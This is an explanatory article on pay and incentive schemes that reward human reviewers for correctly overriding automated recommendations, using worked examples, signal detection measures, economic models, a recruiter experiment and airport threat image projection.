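# Incentive designs that reward correct disagreement with automated systems

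## What counts as correct disagreement

In many workplaces, software proposes a decision (the recommendation) and a person (the reviewer) accepts or changes it. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. For example, a program marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, and a radiologist signs or amends the finding. A grading tool suggests a mark, and a teacher enters that mark or a different one. Organizations employ reviewers largely to catch the system's mistakes, and sometimes the law requires them to. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), this oversight includes the ability to override or disregard the system's output.

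A reviewer with the power to object may have little reason to use it. An objection takes time and may need explaining to a supervisor, while an acceptance takes one click, and most checks of a good system turn up nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that real oversight requires, among other conditions, that overriding the system not harm a reviewer's career where the employer counts throughput. Incentive designs go further and try to give the reviewer a reason to disagree, but only when the system is wrong. This is hard because an employer can easily count disagreements but cannot easily tell which of them were correct.

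### Four outcomes and three reviewers

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. A recommendation is right if it matches the ground truth, which is the answer to the case that someone has established independently of both the reviewer and the system.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Right decision stands | Wrongful override |
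| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed error | Correct override |

The table fits yes-or-no decisions exactly, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong "no" arrives at the right "yes". It fits marks, doses and prices less well, because a reviewer can replace one wrong number with another. Such an override does not count as correct disagreement, even though the recommendation was faulty.

In a hypothetical example, a system issues 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and three reviewers each check all 10,000. Reviewer A accepts every recommendation. Reviewer B overrides 300, of which 120 are wrong and 180 are right. Reviewer C also overrides 120 wrong recommendations, but only 40 right ones.

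| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Missed errors | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 | 180 | 40 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 9,800 | 9,620 | 9,760 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Final decisions that are right | 98.0% | 97.4% | 98.8% |

Any system that logs decisions already contains the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer accepts. A ranks first on this measure but has caught none of the 200 errors, and the organization would get the same 10,000 decisions without A. The share of final decisions that are right is a better measure, but A still beats B on it without looking at a single case. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example of the problem: if 1% of people have a disease, a doctor who tells every patient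 that they are healthy is 99% accurate.

A fixed bonus for each override would be no improvement, because B would earn nearly twice as much as C for finding the same number of errors and overturning 140 more correct decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of desirable oversight, and recommends reading such rates together with reviews of individual cases. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Compared with the system alone, A adds nothing, B leaves 60 more decisions wrong, and C leaves 80 more right. B's record could still be more useful than A's where a missed error does far more harm than a wrongful override.

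### Why reviewers get it wrong in both directions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a substitute for looking carefully themselves. The bias leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. When the software wrongly gave no warning, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group working without any software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct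 an AI system's faulty suggestions when the correction took extra work.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, June 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8; in the lenient version, only one was correct and it deserved a 2. A list beside the exercise labeled each answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. About half of them, chosen at random, read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and the others read that an AI grader had. Each teacher then entered a mark.

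Teachers who left the 5 unchanged ended up 3 points from the fair mark. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from the AI, a raw difference of 14%. The study reports 22%, based on a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and estimates the difference at 0.30 points. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this pattern to people taking strictness in an AI grader as a sign of competence. The data give that explanation some support, but the researchers asked the teachers what they thought of the grader only after the grading was over.

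Employers can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment, for three reasons. The teachers also deferred to the colleague's mark, so the 22% measures only the additional deference due to the AI label. Every recommended mark was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted them all on principle would have looked like an excellent reviewer. Finally, the teachers had nothing to gain from choosing the right mark, because the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey regardless of the answer.

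Some groups defer much more often than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%.

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Underreliance is common enough that any incentive scheme needs to account for it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments about topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. When people's own view conflicted with the AI's advice, they kept their view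 80% of the time if the advice was wrong, but switched to the advice only 34% of the time if it was right.

Those percentages overstate how well people resisted bad advice. Conflicts with correct advice arose in 21% of all cases and conflicts with wrong advice in 13%, so there were roughly 14 wrongful overrides and 10 correct ones per 100 cases. The AI in these datasets was right only 77% of the time. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the same stubbornness would produce far more wrongful overrides for each correct one.

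### Separating skill from willingness to object

A reviewer may override often because of a good eye for errors or because of a low threshold for objecting. Signal detection theory, which grew up around problems such as spotting enemy ships on a radar screen, offers a way to pull the two apart, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The signal in this setting is a wrong recommendation. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly flags. (Usage differs between authors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models in the reviewer's role, counts hits in this way, while Berger and colleagues count it as a hit when a person accepts right advice.)

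B and C both have a hit rate of 120 out of 200, or 60%. B's false-alarm rate is 180 out of 9,800, or 1.84%, and C's is 40 out of 9,800, or 0.41%. Although B's false-alarm rate is below 2%, B makes more wrongful overrides than correct ones because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in this caseload.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and that the reviewer overrides once the evidence passes a threshold. Sound cases and faulty cases each form a bell curve along this scale of evidence. The further apart the two curves lie, the less often the reviewer confuses them. The sensitivity index d′ measures the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula:

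$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.0184) is −2.09. B's d′ is therefore 0.25 + 2.09 = 2.34, and C's is 0.25 + 2.65 = 2.90. A reviewer who cannot tell sound cases from faulty ones at all has a d′ of 0, however many overrides they make.

Robson and colleagues' data show why the measure needs both rates. They asked 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The examiners recognized 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, a small difference. But the novices also declared a match for 52% of the nonmatching pairs, compared with 12% for the examiners. Their pooled counts give a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices.

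Suppose C becomes more willing to object, perhaps because the employer has started to pay for overrides, but its ability to detect errors stays the same. If the hit rate rises to 80% while d′ stays at 2.90, C catches 160 errors instead of 120 but makes about 195 wrongful overrides instead of 40. The share of right final decisions falls from 98.8% to about 97.7%, which is below A's. Examining each case more closely can raise d′, but a badly designed bonus may only make reviewers more willing to object, which does not raise it.

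The index can't be calculated for A, because z(0) is minus infinity. Robson and colleagues describe a common correction, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. This gives A a hit rate of 0.25%, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% and a d′ of 1.08. A gets this respectable score without ever having objected to a recommendation, only because the caseload holds many more right recommendations than wrong ones. The plain counts are a safer guide for a reviewer who hardly ever overrides.

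Chance also limits what any of these rates can show. If a reviewer's observed rate is p over n cases, its standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The sample size for a hit rate is the number of wrong recommendations, not the caseload. If the hit rate is 60%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 errors. A reviewer who handles 1,000 cases meets only about 20 errors, which raises the standard error to 11 points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the observed rate about 95% of the time, so an observed 60% is a poor basis for a bonus because the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 82%.

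### What each design brings to light

An employer's logs normally record only how many recommendations the reviewer accepted and how many the reviewer overrode, which are the column totals of the four-outcome table. Dividing either total into right and wrong decisions requires ground truth, which is seldom available in time during ordinary work. Four designs provide part of that ground truth.

Seeded cases are test cases with known answers that the organization mixes, unmarked, into ordinary work. Those in which the system's recommendation is wrong give the hit rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer correctly overrides, and those in which it is right give the false-alarm rate. If reviewers also record a blind first judgment before seeing the recommendation, the organization can tell which acceptances were changes of mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, pathology experts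 estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images before they saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then crossed a 25% threshold to side with the AI, giving up a wrong answer 29 times and a right one 38 times. An agreement audit estimates missed errors by independently re-examining a random sample of cases in which the reviewer and the system agreed. To award scores or bonuses for correct overrides, the organization must find out the right answers in the cases the reviewer changed, which separates correct overrides from wrongful ones.

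The design determines which reviewers an employer can tell apart. Seeding faulty cases would expose A, who would catch none of them, but B and C would both catch about 60%. An agreement audit would show that 2.0% of A's acceptances were wrong, compared with 0.8% for both B and C. A blind first judgment could show whether A had noticed any of the 200 errors and let them pass. To learn that C is a better reviewer than B, the employer has to seed sound cases as well or check the overrides, of which 75% were correct for C and 40% for B.

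## Why pay for accuracy stops motivating checks as systems improve

An employer with enough ground truth could pay reviewers for being right. Reviewers would earn money for every correct override and lose it for every missed error or wrong override. But Reviewer A, who accepts everything and is still right 98% of the time, would collect nearly all of the pay. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer the system's errors, the less often a careful check finds one, and the more the employer has to pay to make checking worthwhile.

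According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying a better system, letting the system work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and the system together would produce the best results. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", and recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier.

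### How a reviewer decides how hard to look

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalize the result with a model of a reviewer who knows the payment rule and maximizes earnings minus the cost of effort. The model has four parts:

- The system gives a wrong recommendation with probability p.
- The reviewer chooses an effort e, from 0 (accepting without looking) to 1 (checking as thoroughly as possible). The employer cannot observe it.
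- If the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer detects and corrects the error with probability q(e). More effort raises this probability, but by less and less, and full effort catches every error.
- Effort costs the reviewer c(e) in time and fatigue, and each extra bit costs at least as much as the last.

A final decision is wrong only if the system errs and the reviewer misses the error, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

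In the caseload of 10,000 recommendations with 200 errors, p is 0.02, so effort can raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct decision and the reviewer is risk-neutral, which means that only average earnings matter. The reviewer adds effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns:

$$R\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

The primes stand for rates of change. The error rate, p, appears on the left because extra effort earns something only when the recommendation is wrong. If p halves, the employer has to double R to get the same effort.

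Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with the functions q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. The example here uses the same functions, but its amounts are hypothetical and do not come from their paper. An employer wants an effort of 0.8, at which the reviewer catches 160 of the 200 errors at a personal cost of 0.32 per case. The condition above becomes Rp = e, so R must be 0.8/0.02 = 40. The reviewer makes 99.6% of decisions correctly and earns an average of 39.84 per case, about 125 times the cost of the effort. A reviewer who accepted everything would still earn 39.20 for the system's work, so the employer is paying 0.64 per case for the reviewer's own work.

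Theorem 3.1 in the paper extends this to every linear payment rule. To sustain a given level of effort, the employer must pay an average of at least C/p per case, where C depends on the effort but not on the error rate. Spot checks do not lower the average cost. An employer who verifies a random tenth of the decisions must pay 400 for each verified correct one, so the average stays at 39.84.

Other economists have found the same mechanism in different settings. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, call it a free-riding effect. When a firm pays a worker for successful projects, a better machine makes success likelier even if the worker shirks, so the firm must pay the worker more than the effort is worth. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, consider a worker whose careful work always succeeds and whose careless work sometimes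 does. Their conditions imply that the payment for success must be at least the extra cost of care divided by the probability that careless work fails. If careless work fails 2% of the time, the payment must be at least 50 times that extra cost. They also argue that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than for careful work. Firms may then redesign jobs to need only low effort, even where high effort would create more total value.

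### Why it matters that pay cannot fall below zero

All of these models assume that the worker never has to pay the employer. Without this limit, the employer in the example could pay 40 for each correct decision and charge the reviewer a fee of 39.20 per case. The reviewer would gain as much from effort as before, and the average cost would fall from 39.84 to 0.64. But few people would take a job in which bad luck could leave them owing their employer money, and in many places the law would not allow it.

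The floor matters less if the employer calculates pay after many cases instead of after each one. For example, the employer could pay 5,000 for the whole caseload and deduct 40 for each missed error, stopping at zero. Catching an error is still worth 40 to the reviewer, so the best choice of effort is still 0.8. The reviewer misses about 40 errors, loses 1,600 and keeps 3,400, or 0.34 per case. The scheme fails on a small job because the reviewer has too little pay to lose. A batch of 100 cases would pay 50 and contain about two errors, so one deduction of 40 would leave only 10 for the second. At an error rate of 0.2%, the deduction would have to be 400, which is eight times the pay for the batch.

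This way out seems to contradict Theorem 3.2, which covers every rule that depends only on which decisions were correct, including rules that look at a whole batch. It says that the average payment must be at least

$$\mu^{-1}\!\left(C \log \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

Here μ is the value the reviewer places on a payment, which for a risk-neutral reviewer is the amount itself. The expression grows without limit as p approaches zero. But the proof assumes that a single payment rule must sustain the effort at every possible error rate. It therefore applies to an employer who sets a rule once and keeps it while the system improves, but not to one who knows the current error rate and adjusts the deductions to match.

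The minimum also grows slowly. With the functions in the example, C is 0.16, and the minimum is 0.63 per case at an error rate of 2% and 0.99 at 0.2%. A workable rule may cost more than this, but the tenfold increases that make the paradox striking come from linear pay, and the theorem does not show that every accuracy-based rule has to be that expensive.

### Paying only for errors caught

Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to pay for seeded cases. The employer seeds each case with probability ρ, always with a wrong recommendation, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each seeded case they correct. The reviewer cannot tell which cases these are and, according to Theorem 4.1, chooses the effort at which

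$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

The reviewer's incentive to check now depends on the seeding rate ρ, which the employer controls, rather than on the system's error rate p. Improving the system therefore no longer weakens that incentive.

In the example, this condition becomes ρb = e, so an employer who seeds 5% of cases needs a bonus of 16 to get an effort of 0.8. Of 10,000 cases, 500 are seeded. The reviewer corrects 400 of them and earns 6,400, or 0.64 per case. This works only if the planted recommendations are wrong. Many employers already use test questions with known answers, but if the system is as accurate on those as on everything else, the bonus is another form of accuracy pay.

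An employer could instead offer a prize for each correct override of an error. The reviewer would encounter an error in 2% of cases, so the prize would have to be 0.8/0.02 = 40, the same as the payment per correct decision. But the employer would pay it only 160 times, for a total of 6,400 again, or 0.64 per case. Theorem 3.2 does not rule out this scheme, because the prize depends on both whether the original recommendation was wrong and whether the final decision was right.

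| Payment rule | Payment at p = 0.02 | Cost per case | Payment at p = 0.002 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every correct decision | 40 | 39.84 | 400 | 399.84 |
| Bonus for each corrected seeded case, 5% seeded | 16 | 0.64 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Prize for each verified correct override | 40 | 0.64 | 400 | 0.64 |

The seeding cost per case stays the same as the system improves, but the reviewer catches fewer real errors. With 500 seeded cases among the 10,000, the other 9,500 contain 190 real errors at the higher error rate and 19 at the lower one. The employer pays about 42 in bonuses for each real error caught at the higher rate and about 420 at the lower one. Seeding can keep a reviewer attentive to a nearly perfect system at a fixed cost, but the errors caught may eventually not be worth that cost.

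The prize and the seeding bonus cost the same only if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. Most people prefer a steady income to rare large wins. Suppose the reviewer values a payment at its square root, so that four times the money feels only twice as good. The seeding bonus must then rise from 16 to 256, which costs 10.24 per case, and the prize from 40 to 1,600, which costs 25.60 per case. At the lower error rate, seeding still costs 10.24 per case, but the prize costs 256.

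These figures exaggerate the problem because they treat every case separately. Someone who reviews thousands of cases can expect good and bad luck to partly even out, though less so when errors are rare. If 0.2% of cases contain errors, a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases and catches 80% of the errors has a one-in-five chance of earning no prize.

The 0.64 for the prize also leaves out the expense of finding out whether each override was correct. If that takes years, as with a loan that may default, the reviewer waits years for the money. Seeded cases avoid the wait, but the employer must pay to prepare them and for the time reviewers spend on them.

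Accuracy pay is much cheaper if reviewers can tell where the system is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose all 200 errors fall within a recognizable group of 1,000 cases. The error rate in that group is 20%, so a payment of 4 per correct decision is enough. The employer can accept the other 9,000 recommendations without review and pays 3,840 in total instead of 398,400, while the reviewer still catches 160 errors.

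### What the model leaves out

The reviewer in the model never overturns a correct recommendation, which makes the seeding bonus look safer than it is. In yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer could reverse every recommendation without reading the cases. That reviewer would correct every seeded error and earn 0.80 per case for no effort, while an honest reviewer earns 0.64 minus 0.32 for effort. Reversing everything would also make 98% of the ordinary decisions wrong. The prize for correct overrides has the same flaw, but accuracy pay does not, because a reviewer who reversed everything would lose nearly all of their income. An employer who pays for corrections therefore also has to charge for wrongful overrides.

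The employer in the model also knows how effort translates into detection and what that effort costs. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating reviewers who responded to the bonus with only 25% to 75% of the expected effort. Their method still gave more precise results for the money than the alternatives. In the example above, however, such reviewers would catch 20% to 60% of the errors instead of 80%.

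Reviewers may also differ in ways that a single curve does not show. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Tiny differences in how well workers can check lead some of them to switch abruptly between these options. The workers are fully rational, so even without automation bias, they may not check. A bonus that suits the average reviewer could lead some people to check carefully and others not to check at all.

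Detection ability can also decline over time. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox" in which people keep their skills by dealing with the AI's failures and lose them otherwise. The share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed at which people learn from failures and γ is the speed at which their skill fades. As failures become rarer, this share approaches 100%. For radiology, the estimate is more than nine cases in ten. The paradox disappears only if checking a correct output teaches people as much as diagnosing a failure. If it is real, q(e) falls as the system improves, and a bonus that once bought an 80% detection rate will buy less.

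Seeding also relies on reviewers being unable to recognize the seeded cases. Their effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely they think it is to be seeded. If they can partly tell the difference and put this probability at 4% instead of 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.64. If they can always tell the difference, they have no reason to check the ordinary cases.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of seeded cases. The system's past mistakes are the hardest to recognize as seeded, because they are real. The employer can also alter correct recommendations, which is easier to do in large numbers but may leave a recognizable pattern. They add that a pattern does less harm if reviewers have to read the case carefully to find the error. The supply of real mistakes shrinks as the system improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the employer would need 250,000 past cases to obtain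 500 mistakes. The experience of organizations that plant test cases in daily work is the best guide to how often staff recognize them.

The paper's evidence that seeding saves money comes only from simulated reviewers. Yin and colleagues used data from a survey about the 2020 US election and a study of proteins to calculate the cost of estimating certain quantities with a given precision. Their method, which also chooses which cases to send to a person, cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the survey and about 70% less for the proteins. The simulated reviewers followed the same effort and cost functions as in the example above, so the savings depend on people behaving as the model assumes, which the simulations don't test.

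### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, ran an experiment to test whether people put in less effort when the system is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applicants each for a software job, based only on math ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their math, and those test results served as the ground truth. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. Every group had the same payment rule, which was the recruiter's usual hourly rate (about $40 on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

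The first 12 applications were practice. The results below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The times and the recruiters' accuracy combine the average for the group without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of how the other groups differed from it.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
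| Recruiters' decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. This is close to what Yin and colleagues' model would predict, because the functions in the example make effort proportional to the error rate, which fell by 40% (from 25% to 15%). But the model also predicts almost no effort with the near-perfect AI, and recruiters with that AI took as long as those with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the better systems did not save a statistically significant amount of time compared with those working alone. The 38% difference arose because recruiters with the 75% AI slowed down. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how often recruiters clicked to reveal more about an applicant, and this did not differ significantly between the 75% and 85% groups.

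The study is best known for the claim that better AI led to worse decisions. The HBS AI Institute counts it among its foundational research, and Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52, where p here is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems had the same effect). Recruiters with the 75% AI had a clearer lead on a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without AI on both measures, but the differences were not statistically significant.

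Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters reduced the 85% AI's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. For every 100 applicants, they made about 11 more wrongful overrides than correct ones. The recruiters with the 75% AI took longer and were about as accurate as the AI alone. Collins also notes that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so either this wording or the accuracy figures could have caused the differences in behavior. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

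The recruiters' performance is a bigger problem for the theory than the size of the effort effect. Dell'Acqua's model and Yin and colleagues' model both assume that someone who tries hard enough will always find the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, even with a bonus for accuracy. Among recruiters using the 85%-accurate AI, most of the harm came from rejecting good advice, so a payment that made them more willing to object could have lowered their accuracy further.

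## Fictional threats in airport baggage screening

Airports have planted test cases in daily work since the 1990s. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real baggage. Screeners, the security officers who search the images, know that TIP is running but not which bags it will affect. One European airport collected about 1.2 million responses to these planted threats in four years, so TIP provides evidence of how planted cases work with real staff, which simulations cannot provide.

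Most of this evidence concerns search rather than disagreement. At an ordinary cabin baggage checkpoint, no machine proposes a decision before the screener looks at the image, so a screener who finds a projected gun has not overruled a machine. TIP tests disagreement only where a machine has first cleared or flagged the bag. The rest of the evidence is still useful to an employer who wants to plant wrong recommendations, because it shows how many tests a fair score requires and whether people who do well on tests also do well on real cases.

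### From image library to performance record

Projected threats come from a library of X-ray images of weapons and bombs. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* (2025) lists the library approved for UK screening equipment. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each, mostly of homemade bombs. Each object appeared in four images from different angles, so a library held about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

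As bags pass through the machine, the software occasionally picks a threat image and places it at a random position in the picture of a bag. It did so for 2.9% of bags at this airport, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without it. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who does not react within a set time gets a message about the missed threat.

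The system stores each response as a hit or a miss under the screener's login. According to *Threat Image Projection*, by the manufacturer Rapiscan Systems, supervisors can set how often threats appear and how long screeners have to decide, and can compare screeners with one another. The usual score is the hit rate for projected threats. The projections add little direct work. If 2.9% of bags get a projected threat, 10,000 bags produce 290 of them, and each one detected means a second look at one bag.

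However, the score lacks a false-alarm rate, because the system at the airport Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected. Screeners were right to reject many of these bags, which contained forbidden liquids or badly packed electronics.

Some checked-baggage systems avoid this problem by showing a stored picture of an entire bag, with or without a threat inside. Staff can inspect these pictures beforehand and discard unrealistic ones, and they can use the harmless bags to measure how often a screener raises a false alarm. This works only if the screener cannot see the real bag, which would not match the picture.

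### From radar watches to a machine that detects bombs

The idea of mixing artificial signals with real ones is older than airport screening. Radar and sonar operators spend long watches waiting for signals that seldom come. Performance in such work often declines within the first 30 minutes, according to the Swiss research center CASRA (2018). In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested adding artificial signals to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

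In 1990, Congress directed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of airport security. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) set out the FAA's first plan, a trial of threat image projection (TIP) on conventional X-ray machines. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) then covered TIP on a machine that itself looks for explosives.

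The CTX 5000 scans checked bags in cross-section. If its software finds nothing suspicious, it lets the bag through. If it finds a possible explosive, it raises an alarm and shows an operator the images, with the suspicious region outlined, along with the region's density and mass. The operator then clears the bag or declares it suspect, which leads to further checks. The alarm is therefore a recommendation, and clearing the bag overrides it. The override is correct only if the bag contains no bomb.

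Operators have to override the machine often, because it flags many more bags than staff could search by hand. Real bombs are so rare that almost every alarm is false. Cormier and Fobes predicted that operators would gradually lose their ability to tell bombs from harmless objects and become more reluctant to call a bag suspect, since raising a false alarm tends to have unpleasant consequences. They expected TIP to counter both by giving operators practice and a reason to look.

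For this machine, TIP used stored bags with their alarms, and supervisors could control the mix of true and false alarms. This tested whether operators would accept a correct alarm on a bomb and override a false alarm on a harmless bag. But TIP could not test how operators respond when the machine misses a bomb, because operators never see the bags it clears. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same division of labor in checked-baggage screening at US airports, where people get involved only after an algorithm flags an item.

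The FAA planned to run the evaluation in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. A pilot study would expose three or four operators in San Francisco to TIP for at least two weeks. In the main phase, newly trained operators would take a test on stored images, work for eight hours without TIP and two weeks with it, and then take a second test. For the next two months, they would see projected threats less often. The evaluators would track hit rates, false-alarm rates and the time needed to resolve an alarm.

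To meet the minimum standard, operators only had to do about as well on the second test as on the first. No comparison group would spend the same two weeks working without TIP, so even a clear improvement could have come from practice with a new machine. Cormier and Fobes also acknowledged that they might not be able to separate learning from motivation. Their plan scheduled a final report for May 1997 and contains no results, so it documents only what the FAA expected of TIP.

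A separate trial of the machine in San Francisco did produce figures. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* reports results from 131 tests, with false alarms measured on ordinary passengers' bags. The actual rates are secret, so the report gives detection as a percentage of the rate required for certification and false alarms as a percentage of the rate allowed.

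| | Detection (required rate = 100) | False alarms (allowed rate = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 102 | 150 |
| Machine and operator | 89 | 5 |

Based on these figures, operators correctly cleared about 97% of the false alarms, but also cleared about 13% of the bombs that the machine had flagged. With so few tests, the standard error of the 13% figure is at least 3 percentage points, but operators probably did lower detection. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* reports that operators also lowered detection in blind tests in San Francisco and Atlanta.

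This case is awkward for an incentive designer because the operators constantly disagreed with the machine and were nearly always right, but their few wrong overrides could bring down an aircraft. A bonus for each correct override would have rewarded them for clearing bags even more readily. With the stored bomb images, operators are instead rewarded for leaving a correct alarm in place.

Cabin baggage screening may also come to use machine recommendations. Airport Improvement describes a two-week trial in Las Vegas in which an algorithm flagged possible threats while officers continued to review every image. Threat image projection could then insert a fictional threat and leave it unflagged, to test whether officers still search the unflagged parts of the bag themselves.

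### Why people miss rare threats

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Volunteers in an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained radiologists and security officers are susceptible to the effect. The invented caseload of 10,000 recommendations, with an error rate of 2%, would put a reviewer in a similar position.

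A radar signal can vanish while the operator's attention lapses, but, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a screening image stays in view until the person moves on. Screeners who miss a threat have therefore stopped looking too soon or decided wrongly about what they saw. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports both kinds of error. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, answer "no target" sooner and demand more evidence before they answer "yes". Their hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers the newer explanation that people disengage from the task more often when there is seldom anything to find.

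TIP might help by making targets more frequent and by giving screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes a later series of experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies, including slower responses, pairs of searchers and images with several targets. The only remedy that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms.

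This result supports TIP only in part. TIP spreads its threats out, so they are still rare, appearing in 2.9% of bags. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Wolfe and colleagues also found that adding a frequent kind of target did not help people find a rare kind. Seeing familiar guns from the TIP library may therefore do little to prepare screeners for an unfamiliar bomb.

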